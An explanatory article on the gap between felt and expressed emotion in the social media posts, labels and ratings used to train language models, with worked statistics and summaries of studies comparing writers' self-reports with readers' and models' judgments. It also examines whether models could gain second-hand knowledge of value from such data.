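# Expressed and felt emotion in the text and labels that train AI

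## What is the difference between felt and expressed emotion, and why does it matter for AI?

Felt emotion is the emotional state a person is in. Expressed emotion is the emotion a person conveys in words, images or ratings, whether or not they feel it. The two often differ. People hide anger from an employer, exaggerate grief at a funeral, and answer "fine, thanks" on bad days. The difference matters for AI because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained without direct access to anyone's feelings. They learn about human emotion from what people wrote and from the labels and ratings that people or other models added.

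### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Theorists don't agree on a definition of emotion, but most accept that a typical episode has several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) illustrates them with a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker judges the bear to be dangerous and feels something unpleasant. The hiker's heart speeds up, eyelids rise and jaw drops. The hiker also tends to flee and focuses on little else. A bystander could observe some of this, but a reader learns about it only if the hiker writes it down.

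Emotions arise partly from what psychologists call an appraisal, a person's evaluation of an event as, for instance, unfair, unexpected or harmful to their goals. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger stress in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) that appraisals are subjective. They depend on what a person values and wants, so the same event can anger one person and frighten another.

Researchers describe an emotion either with a category, such as anger or joy, or with positions on a few scales. The two most common scales are valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, and arousal, which is how calm or excited the person is. Sadness and anger are both unpleasant, but anger is higher in arousal. Fear and anger are close together on both scales, so valence and arousal alone hardly distinguish them.

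Perceived emotion, a third notion, is the emotion a reader or listener attributes to the writer or speaker. Labelled emotion is what a dataset records, and it depends on who did the labelling. A first-party label comes from the text's author, while a third-party label comes from anyone else, such as a crowdworker (someone paid to do small online tasks) or a language model. Few studies collect all of these for the same text. Bagdon and colleagues did so by asking 1,101 people for social media posts about events that had made them feel an emotion. The participants labelled both what they had felt at the event and what the post expressed, and three readers then tried to reconstruct those answers for each of 1,440 posts.

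Much of the difference between felt and expressed emotion comes from display rules, the social norms about which emotions to show. The psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen proposed them to explain why cultures that share the same facial expressions can still appear to differ. *Facial Expression and Emotion* (Ekman, 1993) describes the rules as prescriptions about "who can show which emotions, to whom, and when". A textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges lists six ways people manage what they show. They can amplify an emotion, tone it down, mask it with a different one, show nothing, simulate an emotion they do not have, or qualify the one they show, as with an angry remark that ends in a smile. Ekman also found that concealed feelings sometimes show in the face and voice. Written text has neither, so writers have more control over the emotions they express.

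Researchers usually measure felt emotion by asking people what they felt, but self-reports are imperfect. Ekman warns against relying only on questionnaires or on accounts people give after the emotion has passed, and adds that even what they say during an emotion may not reveal what they feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related criticism of appraisal research, that people who explain what made them angry may be describing what would make anger appropriate rather than what caused it. Bodily measures can't easily replace self-reports, because scientists have not settled whether each emotion has its own bodily profile. A self-report is also an expression, so comparing a post with its author's questionnaire answers means comparing a public expression with a more private one that is probably closer to the feeling.

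### From a feeling to a model

An invented case shows where the changes can occur. A warehouse manager dismisses a worker, Marek, for the manager's own error. Ines, who works beside Marek, hears about it that afternoon. She appraises the dismissal as unfair and becomes angry. She is also afraid because she could be next. Another colleague, who never liked Marek, feels relief. None of these emotions has been recorded yet.

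In the evening Ines writes a public post. The record now holds her words, the date and her account name. She leaves out her fear because she thinks it would look weak, and she emphasizes her anger with capital letters because she wants Marek's friends to know whose side she is on. She also leaves out the manager's error, which everyone at the warehouse knows about but strangers don't.

The platform then ranks the post against others and shows it to some users, who share it, reply to it or scroll past. It stores counts of those actions and the text of the replies. Ines's wording doesn't change, but users' reactions affect how much of the public record comes from her post. An angry post that spreads adds copies and replies to that record, while a resigned one may remain a single page that nobody opens. Ines can also see the counts and may write her next post with them in mind.

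Some weeks later, a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, reaches the page. The AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs one called ClaudeBot. In its system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that the crawler follows site owners' instructions about crawling and does not enter pages that require a password or a sign-in. A crawler of this kind copies what Ines posted publicly, but not the message she sent her sister the same night, in which she admitted that she was frightened.

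A public post may also reach the training data by another route, or not at all. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, describes the most relevant crawled sites as technical documentation, open-source software, reference, document-sharing and mathematics sites. A complaint about a warehouse might instead come from Common Crawl, a public repository of web pages that Anthropic also uses.

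Filters then remove part of the collection, and the model trains only on what remains. Anthropic names two methods: deduplication, which removes repeated copies, and classification, in which a program sorts documents into kinds. Deduplication could reduce a thousand identical reposts of Ines's text to one, undoing some of the platform's amplification. If she swore, a classifier built to catch abusive language could remove the post.

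Most training text never gets an emotion label. But suppose a research team picks Ines's post for a dataset and pays a crowdworker to label it. The crowdworker has never met her and does not know about the manager's error. The crowdworker chooses "anger" from a list of six emotions, and the dataset records only that word. The label isn't wrong, but it leaves out Ines's fear, which the post didn't show, and it does not distinguish the anger she felt from the anger she added for her audience.

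Finally, a model trains on the post, the label, or both. Each example slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model mostly retains patterns found across many texts, with little trace of any one writer. It may learn that people who describe an unfair dismissal write angrily. It can only learn that they are often frightened too if enough other people wrote that down.

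### Three uses of human reactions in training

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict existing text. Anthropic says the text used to train Claude Opus 5 contains more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, argue that representing people's emotional states probably helps with prediction, since a frustrated customer words a complaint differently from a satisfied one. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern for each emotion from the model's internal activity. The patterns became active on matching passages in other documents and influenced what the model wrote. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*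 (2026), these patterns come from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. Pretraining rewards predicting the words on the page, so if Ines had masked her anger with a polite sentence, the polite sentence would have been the right answer. Fiction is a partial exception because a novelist can supply both the polite sentence and the anger beneath it, though the anger is a character's rather than a real person's.

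Annotation means attaching labels or ratings to data used to train or test a model. The labels depend on the question annotators are asked. For *EmoBank* (2022), a dataset with five-point scales for valence, arousal and the sense of control, crowdworkers rated the author's emotion in one task and an average reader's emotion in another. *EmoBank* deliberately avoided asking about the crowdworkers' own feelings, partly to make careless work easier to detect. *Persona-E$^2$* (2026) instead asked, "How would you feel when reading this event?" One honest annotator could therefore give Ines's post three different labels: anger for Ines, sympathy for the average reader, and boredom for the annotator, who has already read many similar posts. Most emotion datasets use third-party labels of the author's emotion, which are cheap to collect at scale, but in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025)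 such labels agreed only weakly with participants' own.

Preference tuning comes later and adjusts a model towards outputs that human or AI raters prefer. Usually, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms to select preferred answers, and may also train on chats that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose Ines asks a chatbot how to support Marek, and a rater compares an indignant reply with a calm one. The rater may well feel something about how Marek was treated, but the record shows only which reply the rater chose. A rater who is indignant on Marek's behalf can still choose the calm reply because the instructions call for a professional tone or because the indignant one was too long.

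### The claim at stake

All three uses give a model a great deal of evidence about how people react to good and bad things. One argument holds that a model could get from this evidence some knowledge of what is good and bad, even if it feels nothing itself. The argument has three premises:

1. Emotions give people access to value. In being angry at Marek's dismissal, Ines becomes aware that it is unjust.
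2. The data that train AI models record those emotions.
3. A model that learns the data gains access to value at second hand.

The model would gain derivative access to value, meaning knowledge that it has only because its training data records the reactions of beings who perceive value emotionally.

The first premise rests on the perceptual theory of emotion, the view that emotions present things as good or bad, much as sight presents things as coloured, and can therefore justify beliefs about value. In the standard example, a walker meets a growling dog and is afraid. On the perceptual theory, the walker experiences the dog as dangerous, which is a reason to believe that it is dangerous, just as seeing a red car is a reason to believe that the car is red. Further information can cancel either reason, for example if the walker learns that the dog is behind a fence or that the car is under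 a red street lamp.

The comparison with sight also explains why people can fear something they know is safe. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a visitor on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon can judge the platform safe and still be afraid. Similarly, a pencil in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Milona and Naar, in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, divide the theory into a psychological part, that emotions are experiences of value, and an epistemological part, that these experiences share the features that make ordinary perception a good source of knowledge. Both parts have critics. Some object that fear, unlike sight, always depends on a prior perception or belief about the thing feared.

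The third premise requires that knowledge of value can somehow pass to a system that may feel nothing. The closest familiar model is testimony, or learning from what others say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) describes the philosopher Adam Pelser's comparison: colour-blind people can learn from others that an object is red, and a person incapable of awe can learn from others that something is sublime, though neither experiences the quality directly. Milona and Naar class testimony as a non-basic source of justification because it relies on some other way of acquiring the justification.

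Research on felt and expressed emotion tests the second premise. A colour-blind person can reasonably trust other people's reports of colour because those people can usually see the colour and have little reason to misreport it. The argument about AI assumes something similar about the emotional reactions in training data, even after writers have edited them, platforms have ranked them, and they have been filtered and labelled. Ines may have written an angry post because the dismissal was unjust and she felt angry about it, or because everyone else on the shift had written angrily. Her post conveys what her anger revealed to her in the first case, but what the shift expected of her in the second. The model trains on the words, which could be the same in both cases.

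## How closely does what people write match what they felt?

Bagdon and colleagues can measure the difference between felt and expressed emotion because they asked authors to label both. Their dataset, Mult²EMo, contains 7,200 social media posts, each with text and an image, collected between July 2025 and February 2026 from native English speakers in the UK and Ireland.

### Felt and expressed emotion in the same post

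In each survey, participants recalled an event that had caused one target emotion (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise). They described the event, rated it on 21 appraisals and labelled the emotions. The main emotion the author had felt differed from the main one they had expressed in about 10% of posts, averaged over the six emotions. The share was 2% for joy and 15% for disgust.

That figure covers only the main emotion, and people often feel several at once. Authors expressed fewer emotions than they had felt in 60% of posts, and more in only 2%. The emotions they left out tended to be negative. Ines, who felt anger and fear but expressed only the anger, would count as a match in the 10% figure and as an omission in the 60% figure.

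Part of the 60% may come from how the questionnaire was designed. For the event, authors chose one main emotion and then rated how intensely they had felt each emotion. For the post, they first ticked the emotions that were present. People may leave a faint emotion unticked even if they would have given it a low rating.

### What readers recovered

Each emotion had 240 posts with three readers apiece. Bagdon and colleagues scored the readers' answers with F1, a standard measure in machine learning that runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. For anger, precision is the share of the posts readers called angry that the authors had also called angry. Recall is the share of the authors' angry posts that readers picked out. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

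F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose authors label 240 posts as angry, readers label 200 posts as angry, and 100 posts are in both sets. Precision is 100/200, or .50, and recall is 100/240, or about .42, which gives an F1 of about .45. Bagdon and colleagues calculated an F1 for each of six emotions and averaged them. Random guessing among six equally common emotions would score about .17.

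| Main emotion | Main felt and expressed emotion differ | Post shows fewer emotions than author felt | Readers' F1 against author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13% | 78% | .44 |
| Disgust | 15% | 69% | .38 |
| Fear | 9% | 63% | .44 |
| Joy | 2% | 43% | .58 |
| Sadness | 7% | 64% | .60 |
| Surprise | 14% | 40% | .35 |
| Average | 10% | 60% | .47 |

Readers' F1 score for joy was only .58, even though they missed joy only 60 times in 720 attempts, a recall of about .92. These figures imply a precision of about .42, so most of the posts that readers took for joyful expressed something else, according to their authors. One author posted a photograph to commemorate a mother who had died, and labelled it as sadness. Two of the three readers chose joy, including one who saw only a son with his mother.

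Readers agreed with each other (.57) more than with the authors (.47), and taking the majority answer of three readers raised the score only to .48. Readers shared some of their mistakes, and they tended to imagine the same event behind a post, often the wrong one. Their F1 was .34 in the quarter of posts where their descriptions of the event were furthest from the author's, and .61 in the quarter where they were closest.

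The posts lacked some of what readers needed. Bagdon and colleagues trained a small model to predict the expressed emotion, and its score rose from .51 to .60 when they replaced the post's text with the writer's later description of the event. They had removed the target emotion's name from these descriptions, so the improvement probably came from details the writers had left out of their posts, like the manager's error that Ines didn't mention.

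Readers found it even harder to guess how the author had appraised the event, for example whether it clashed with the author's standards or whether someone else had caused it. Their guesses were about as accurate as giving the dataset's average answer every time. This matters for the argument about value because Ines's appraisal of the dismissal as unfair connects her anger to injustice, and a reader can recognize the anger without knowing what it was about.

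On posts where the main felt and expressed emotions differed, readers' average F1 fell by .25, to roughly .22. Bagdon and colleagues scored readers against the emotion the writer claimed to have expressed, so the low score means readers often missed even the displayed emotion. The hidden feeling may have shown through, or the writers may have been unsure what they had expressed. The samples are small, especially for joy, with about five posts (2% of 240).

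### What the 10% can show

Several features of the survey probably make the 10% too low. Authors could choose only events they had posted about, so the data leave out people who were furious and posted nothing, as well as private messages like the one Ines sent her sister. This selection seems to have been uneven across emotions, since surveys about joy filled up within days, while those about anger, disgust and fear took months. Some people may have had no such posts, and others may not have wanted to share them with researchers.

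Authors also gave both labels in one survey, after the event. Someone who no longer remembers a feeling clearly can reread the post and infer it from there, and the two labels will then agree whatever the person felt at the time. The survey had already named the target emotion, which may have drawn both answers towards it. In the questionnaire as Bagdon and colleagues print it, the question about the intensity of the emotions in the post is worded as how intensely the author "felt" them as a result of the event, so some authors may have rated the intensity of their own feelings twice.

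However, some of the 10% of mismatches probably reflect indecision between emotions rather than concealment. About half of anger posts also express disgust, and vice versa, while 62% of surprise posts also express joy. An author who felt anger and disgust about equally could name one for the event and the other for the post without hiding anything. Disgust, surprise and anger are also the three emotions with the most mismatches.

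The 10% figure is a sound estimate of how often people who chose to post, and later agreed to show the post to researchers, remember expressing a different main emotion from the one they felt. It does not measure the share of feelings that the public record distorts.

### Emotion words and mood at the time

Psychologists can avoid much of the recall problem by asking people how they feel several times a day, a method called experience sampling. In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window...* (2019), Kross, Verduyn and colleagues used this method in four studies of young adults, comparing reports of mood during the day with the emotion words in the participants' Facebook posts. Neither measure predicted the other. When the researchers simulated much larger numbers of observations, significant relationships appeared, but in three of the six models the relationship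 was in the wrong direction.

The posts contained information about mood that the word counts didn't capture. Human judges rated how emotional the same posts were, and their ratings predicted the writers' reported feelings in every analysis. Researchers usually count words with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates what share of a text's words are on lists, such as lists of positive or negative words. This method scores "a great disaster" as partly positive. Language models take context into account, as the judges did, so the failure of word counts doesn't show that such models must fail too.

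*The Language of Well-Being* (2020) describes a similar test on speech. The researchers gave students at an American university a small device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes. Four times a day, the students reported how they had felt during a particular hour. The main analysis matched 1,579 of these reports, from 185 students, with what the students had said around that time. LIWC's emotion scores tracked neither positive nor negative feelings, but students reported more positive emotion when they talked more than usual.

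Research assistants also listened to the recordings and rated how each student seemed to feel. Their ratings rose and fell with the students' own, with standardized coefficients of .37 for positive emotion and .16 for negative emotion. If these are read as correlations, the assistants' ratings accounted for about 14% of the variation in reported positive emotion and less than 3% of the variation in negative emotion. The assistants could also hear tone of voice, which a transcript lacks. The weaker result for negative emotion fits with Mult²EMo, where authors tended to leave negative feelings out.

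The recordings also suggest that speech oversampled the students' better moments. On a five-point scale, their average positive emotion was 3.62 when the researchers counted only reports with enough speech around them, and 3.46 when they included the quieter hours. The feelings that people never post about may also be less positive than those they do post about, although nobody in Mult²EMo could report those unposted feelings.

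### Why averages agree better than individuals

What people write matches what they report feeling much more closely for whole populations than for individuals. Over 20 days in November 2020, the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* collected 268,128 answers from its online readers about their mood. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022), in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, compared the daily share of positive answers with the tone of 452,013 posts in the newspaper's forum. They measured tone by averaging LIWC scores with those of a neural network trained to classify how positive or negative a text is. The correlation was .93. For posts by Austrian Twitter users it was .63, and it rose to .90 when the researchers shifted the Twitter data by one day, a step they hadn't planned in advance. They describe earlier comparisons for individuals as finding only low to moderate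 correlations.

Both results can be true at once. Treat a person's feeling on a given day as a shared mood, which rises and falls with news that everyone hears, plus a personal part that depends on their own life. What the person writes is that feeling plus everything else that affects the tone of a post, such as politeness, jokes, exaggeration and the choice of topic:

felt = shared + personal

written = shared + personal + everything else

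In an invented example, the three parts are independent, and their variances (a measure of how much each one varies) are 1 for the shared mood, 9 for the personal part and 90 for everything else. For one person, the correlation between felt and written emotion is the square root of 10/100, or about .32. If we then average 10,000 posts and 10,000 mood reports for each day, fewer than *Der Standard* had, the personal part and everything else mostly cancel out, because one writer's exaggeration offsets another's restraint. Their variance in the averages is 10,000 times smaller, while the shared mood keeps its variance of 1. The correlation between the two daily averages is above .99, even though no individual post is more accurate. This holds even if the people who post are not the people who answer the survey.

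Averaging works in this example only because each writer misstates their feelings independently of the others. If everyone exaggerates in the same direction, the exaggeration remains in the average. A correlation wouldn't reveal it either, since it only measures whether two series rise and fall together. Every post in the forum could have been much angrier than its writer, and Pellert and colleagues could still have found a correlation of .93. Emotions are also signals to other people, as the World Happiness Report (2022) points out, so writers have reasons to send similar signals in similar situations.

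Averaging also can't recover emotion that a measure fails to detect. In the newspaper's forum, LIWC's score for negative words had a correlation of only .03 with the daily share of positive mood, though an accurate measure should have had a clearly negative correlation. Pellert and colleagues suggest that Austrians may complain and swear in dialect words that aren't in the program's dictionary. The sentiment classifier's score for negative tone had a stronger correlation, −.57, but this was still weaker than the .89 for its positive tone score.

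How closely expressed emotion matches felt emotion also depends on what researchers average over. The students' listeners could follow changes in a student's mood but were poor at telling which students were happier in general. Over the whole recording period, the correlation between listeners' and students' average ratings was .13 for positive emotion and a statistically insignificant .11 for negative emotion. Averaging over a week doesn't remove a student's consistent tendency to sound cheerful. Regional comparisons may have a similar problem. Pellert and colleagues cite work that found low or even negative correlations between positive words and reported well-being across US regions, perhaps because regions differ in how people write as well as in how they feel.

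Pretraining resembles averaging in this respect. Ines's personal quirks will mostly cancel out, but if nearly everyone who writes about an unfair dismissal hides their fear, more posts will only make that pattern look more certain. The same problem occurred on a small scale in Mult²EMo, where a majority vote could not correct misreadings that the readers shared.

### When text improves and mood does not

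A recent trial shows how a situation can shift what many people write in the same direction. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools for practising mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to regulate their emotions. Forty-two students completed the 30-day study. One group used a website, one an ordinary chatbot, and one a chatbot that coached them through exercises and gave feedback.

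Before and after practice, students reported their mood by choosing one of five faces, from crying to very happy, which the researchers converted to a 0–10 scale. For the two chatbot groups, a sentiment classifier also scored the first and last messages of each session from 0 to 10. The sentiment score rose by an average of 4.28 points with the coaching chatbot and 1.59 with the ordinary one. Reported mood rose by only 0.61 and 0.14 points, and that difference was not statistically significant. The median change in mood was zero in all three groups.

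The students' words did become more positive, and the classifier probably measured the change accurately. Two people who didn't know which chatbot a message came from rated a sample, and their scores agreed well with the classifier's, including on the change from first to last message. A likely reason for the change is the structure of a coaching session, which may begin with the student describing a problem and end with them applying a skill to it. Students can write a constructive last message because the exercise calls for one, while feeling much the same as before.

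The trial doesn't prove that the coaching left mood unchanged. With about 14 students in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and its five-face scale can't record small improvements. Ye and colleagues treat the text score as a measure of the language, not of the student's emotional state. Still, anyone who had only the transcripts would have concluded that the coaching chatbot made students feel much better.

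### How good is self-report as a yardstick?

All these comparisons use self-report as the standard, but there is no perfect way to check self-reports themselves. Emotions also involve the body and behaviour, so researchers can measure heart rate or sweating, or code facial expressions. These measures typically agree only weakly with what people say they felt, according to a 2009 review by the psychologists Iris Mauss and Michael Robinson that *The Language of Well-Being* cites. A mismatch between a post and a self-report therefore doesn't clearly show that the post is wrong about what the person felt.

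Two measures of emotion may agree weakly because one of them is bad, or because each captures a different part of the emotion. A person can be angry with a steady pulse, for example, and climbing the stairs can make the pulse race. The researchers who recorded the students' speech allow for the second explanation even with LIWC, suggesting that emotion words might reflect a part of emotion that people express but aren't consciously aware of.

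When two measures disagree, a third can help show which is wrong. In the speech study, the third measure was the listeners' ratings. These correlated with the students' self-reports at .37 and .16, while their strongest correlation with any LIWC emotion score was .09. This suggests that the self-reports contained real information that the word counts lacked. It isn't conclusive, because a student who wants to seem cheerful may both sound cheerful and tick "happy", and the listeners would then agree with a self-report that was wrong.

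Random error can explain some of the disagreement. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. For positive emotion, it was .84 for the students' reports and .85 for the listeners' combined ratings. Dividing .37 by the square root of .84 × .85 gives about .44, which is roughly the agreement to expect if neither measure contained random error, so most of the disagreement remains. Reliability also doesn't measure consistent errors, such as a habit of reporting more cheer than one feels.

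Self-report is probably still the right measure for the argument about value. On the perceptual theory, what matters is how the dismissal appeared to Ines, and a heart monitor can't show that it appeared unjust. She can say so in a private questionnaire or a public post, but both are expressions, and she may overstate her anger in both if she wants to see herself as someone who stands up for a colleague. The two would then match, and a researcher would wrongly count the post as an accurate record of what she felt.

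## Can readers, or models trained on readers' labels, tell what the writer felt?

Readers can usually tell from a text whether its writer felt good or bad. They are much less reliable at identifying which emotion the writer felt and how the writer judged the event that prompted it. Models have the same difficulty, including those that score higher than human readers.

### Why outsiders do most of the labelling

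Researchers mostly use third-party labels because writers are hard to reach. A team can download millions of old posts, but the writers may have posted under pseudonyms years ago, and few would remember what they felt. Crowdworkers can label any text, in any quantity and under the same instructions.

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents a widely used dataset of 58,009 English Reddit comments written between 2005 and January 2019. 82 annotators from India labelled the comments, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Three annotators labelled each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no emotion in common. They saw neither the comment's author nor the forum where it was posted. They were told to pick the emotions the writer had expressed, or "neutral" if they were not certain of any.

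At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. Demszky and colleagues also showed statistically that annotators used the 27 emotions in consistent and distinct ways, and they present this as evidence of high-quality labels. However, nobody asked the commenters what they felt, so these figures can't show how many labels were right.

### Asking the authors

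For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 recent social media posts from 123 people in the United States and asked them to tick every emotion in each of their own posts from the GoEmotions list. Six annotators then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

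Simple percentages of agreement are misleading here because most posts don't express most emotions. Suppose authors mark anger in 10 of 100 posts, annotators also mark it in 10, and only 4 posts are in both sets. The two sides agree on 88 posts: those 4, and the 84 that neither side marked. But if each side had picked its 10 posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

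kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (.88 − .82) / (1 − .82), or about .33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In the study, the kappas between outsiders and authors ranged from 0 to .45, depending on the emotion. The F1 scores, averaged over emotions, were also low:

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad groups |
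|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who shared the author's demographics | .38 | .29 | .32 | .47 |
| Other annotators | .36 | .24 | .28 | .45 |
| Language models | .38 | .50 | .40 | .54 |

The models scored higher than the annotators because they had better recall, finding more of the emotions that authors had ticked. Their precision was about the same. The models chose "neutral" for only 0.1% of posts, while the authors chose it for 6.3%.

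The last column shows the scores after Li and colleagues merged the 28 labels into seven groups, so that mistaking excitement for joy no longer counted as an error. Scores rose, but too little for confusion between similar emotions to explain the mismatch. Some posts gave readers few clues about what the writer felt. One writer, for example, introduced a pet ringneck dove called Toki in two short sentences and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

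Li and colleagues asked writers which emotions their posts expressed, so the study compares perceived emotion with expressed emotion, although they present it as a test of whether outsiders can recover a writer's private state. The match with felt emotion is probably worse, since the writers in Mult²EMo often left out feelings they had. Li and colleagues also judged that 9.2% of the writers' own labels had no reasonable basis in the post. Some of these labels may be careless answers, while others may be real feelings that only the writer could see in the post.

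### Polite customers

In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, 179 participants played customers with problems such as a disrupted flight. They chatted with what they believed was an automated agent, although a person was writing its replies. Afterwards, each participant labelled their own emotions in each message of their first conversation. Three outside annotators labelled the same messages.

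The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two annotators and can count overlapping sets of labels as partial agreement. Alpha was .61 among the outside annotators and only .21 between them and the participants.

Annotators agreed almost perfectly on gratitude, with a kappa of .96, probably because they looked for phrases like "thank you". Yet participants reported gratitude in only about a third of the messages where annotators saw it. People often thank a company out of politeness. By contrast, in more than 70% of the cases where anyone used the labels fear, relief or admiration, only the participant did.

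The participants' problems were invented, so their feelings may have been weaker than a real customer's. Some may also have reported what their character would have felt. The gap for real customers could therefore be larger or smaller.

### Felt emotion in speech

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models can tell from recordings and transcripts what speakers felt. They trained models on observers' ratings of 237 hours of podcast recordings, then used the models to predict speakers' own ratings of valence and arousal in two other datasets, MuSE and IEMOCAP.

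They scored the predictions with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for useless ones:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of predictions + variance of self-reports + squared difference of their means)

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low. If five speakers rate their valence as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a model predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1. The CCC is twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference between the means, which here is (2 × 2) / (2 + 2 + 2²), or .50.

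The models trained on podcasts predicted observers' ratings of the MuSE recordings with a CCC of up to .64 for valence and .48 for arousal. They predicted the speakers' own ratings much less well, with a CCC of about .3 for valence and close to 0 for arousal. The models had learned something about how excited people sound, but in MuSE this had almost no connection with how excited the speakers said they were.

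The results were quite different for IEMOCAP, where the best model reached .42 for speakers' valence and .53 for their arousal. Human observers' ratings also matched speakers' own far better in IEMOCAP (.78 for valence and .56 for arousal) than in MuSE (.35 and −.18).

El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the self-reports explains much of this. MuSE speakers rated themselves right after talking for about two minutes, when they could still notice a racing heart or a tense stomach. IEMOCAP speakers later watched recordings of themselves and rated clips that averaged about four seconds. They saw and heard what any observer would, so their ratings are partly third-party labels. IEMOCAP's conversations were also acted, so the speakers were trying to make emotions visible. The datasets differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters, but MuSE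 is probably the better test of felt emotion.

The models did much better when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. The language model gpt-oss-20b scored each transcript's personal significance from 1 to 5, considering factors such as whether the speaker was describing a real or hypothetical event. At level 5, the same model's predictions of self-reported valence reached a CCC of .8 in MuSE and .7 in IEMOCAP. At levels 1 and 2, its CCC was near 0 in MuSE and about .25 in IEMOCAP.

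This would be encouraging for the argument about value, which depends most on how people react to things they care about. But the scores for how much the topic mattered came from a language model, not the speakers, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them for obvious errors. The model may have given high scores to transcripts in which the emotion was easy to read. That would make the result nearly circular, although other models also did well on the same recordings.

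The CCC could also rise even if the predictions got no better. Suppose a model's predictions equal the self-reports plus a random error with a variance of 1. If people talk about trivial things and their valence varies little, with a variance of .25, the CCC is .5 / 1.5, or .33. If they talk about weddings and funerals and the variance is 2, the CCC is 4/5, or .80, though the errors are the same size. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence in MuSE (.01), but valence could still vary more when people talk about significant things, because very good and very bad experiences would cancel out in that correlation.

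### Guessing the author's word

Some writers name their emotion in the text, which gives researchers first-party labels without a survey. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected about 33,700 Reddit posts with phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion word. They hid the word and had 14 language models guess it. Their benchmark, EXPRESS, covers 251 emotion words.

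GPT-4o guessed the exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar posts with their answers. Exact matching is a harsh test, since "annoyed" and "irritated" are nearly the same. Shu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the guessed word and the correct one had the same associations with eight basic emotions and with positive and negative sentiment. By this measure, GPT-4o scored only 39%, or 44% with examples. On a sample of 1,000 posts, its accuracy was the same with whole posts, which averaged 1,353 words, as with extracts of 353 words.

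The leading models often chose a milder word than the author did, such as "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified". They also overused a few words, including "anxious" and "frustrated", where authors used a wider range.

Three emotion experts then compared GPT-4o's word with the author's, without knowing which was which, in 213 posts where the two words had different associations. A majority preferred the model's word in 97 posts and the author's in 89. This is close to a tie, especially since the experts were unanimous in only 36% of cases. Even specialists can find a model's guess as believable as the author's own word.

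The writer's word is itself a public expression. Someone who was only angry may write "furious" for effect. A model that predicted "angry" would then be closer to the feeling, but its prediction would still count as an error, as it would in pretraining.

### What the writer made of the event

In *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023) tested whether readers can recover a writer's appraisals of an event as well as the writer's emotion. They gave each writer an emotion and asked them to complete a sentence such as "I felt anger when" with a real event that had caused it. Writers also rated 21 appraisals of the event from 1 to 5. The researchers collected 6,600 descriptions. For 1,200 of them, they removed the emotion words and had five readers reconstruct the writer's answers.

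The writers' labels here described what they had felt, unlike those in Li and colleagues' study, although the writers were recalling the feeling later and the researchers had chosen the emotion. Readers picked the right one of 13 options (twelve emotions and "no emotion") 50% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

Troiano and colleagues found that readers' average appraisal ratings for each emotion were always within one point of writers' on a five-point scale, and they conclude that readers reconstruct appraisals successfully. But averages can match even when individual readings are wrong, as with the newspaper forum's daily mood. For individual texts, the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 1.57 points.

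Readers' combined answers were most accurate about how pleasant the event had been (an error of 1.10) and least accurate about whether someone had broken laws or social norms (1.77). This is the same problem for the argument about value as in Mult²EMo, because readers may see that the dismissal upset Ines without seeing that she thought the manager had broken a rule.

### Why agreement does not show accuracy

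Annotators can agree with each other about a text and still be wrong about what its author felt, so checking their labels requires asking the author. Several of the studies compared outside readers with each other and with the author, and they usually agreed with each other more. The difference was large for the customers, moderate in Mult²EMo, and small in the study by Troiano and colleagues, where readers agreed with each other 52% of the time.

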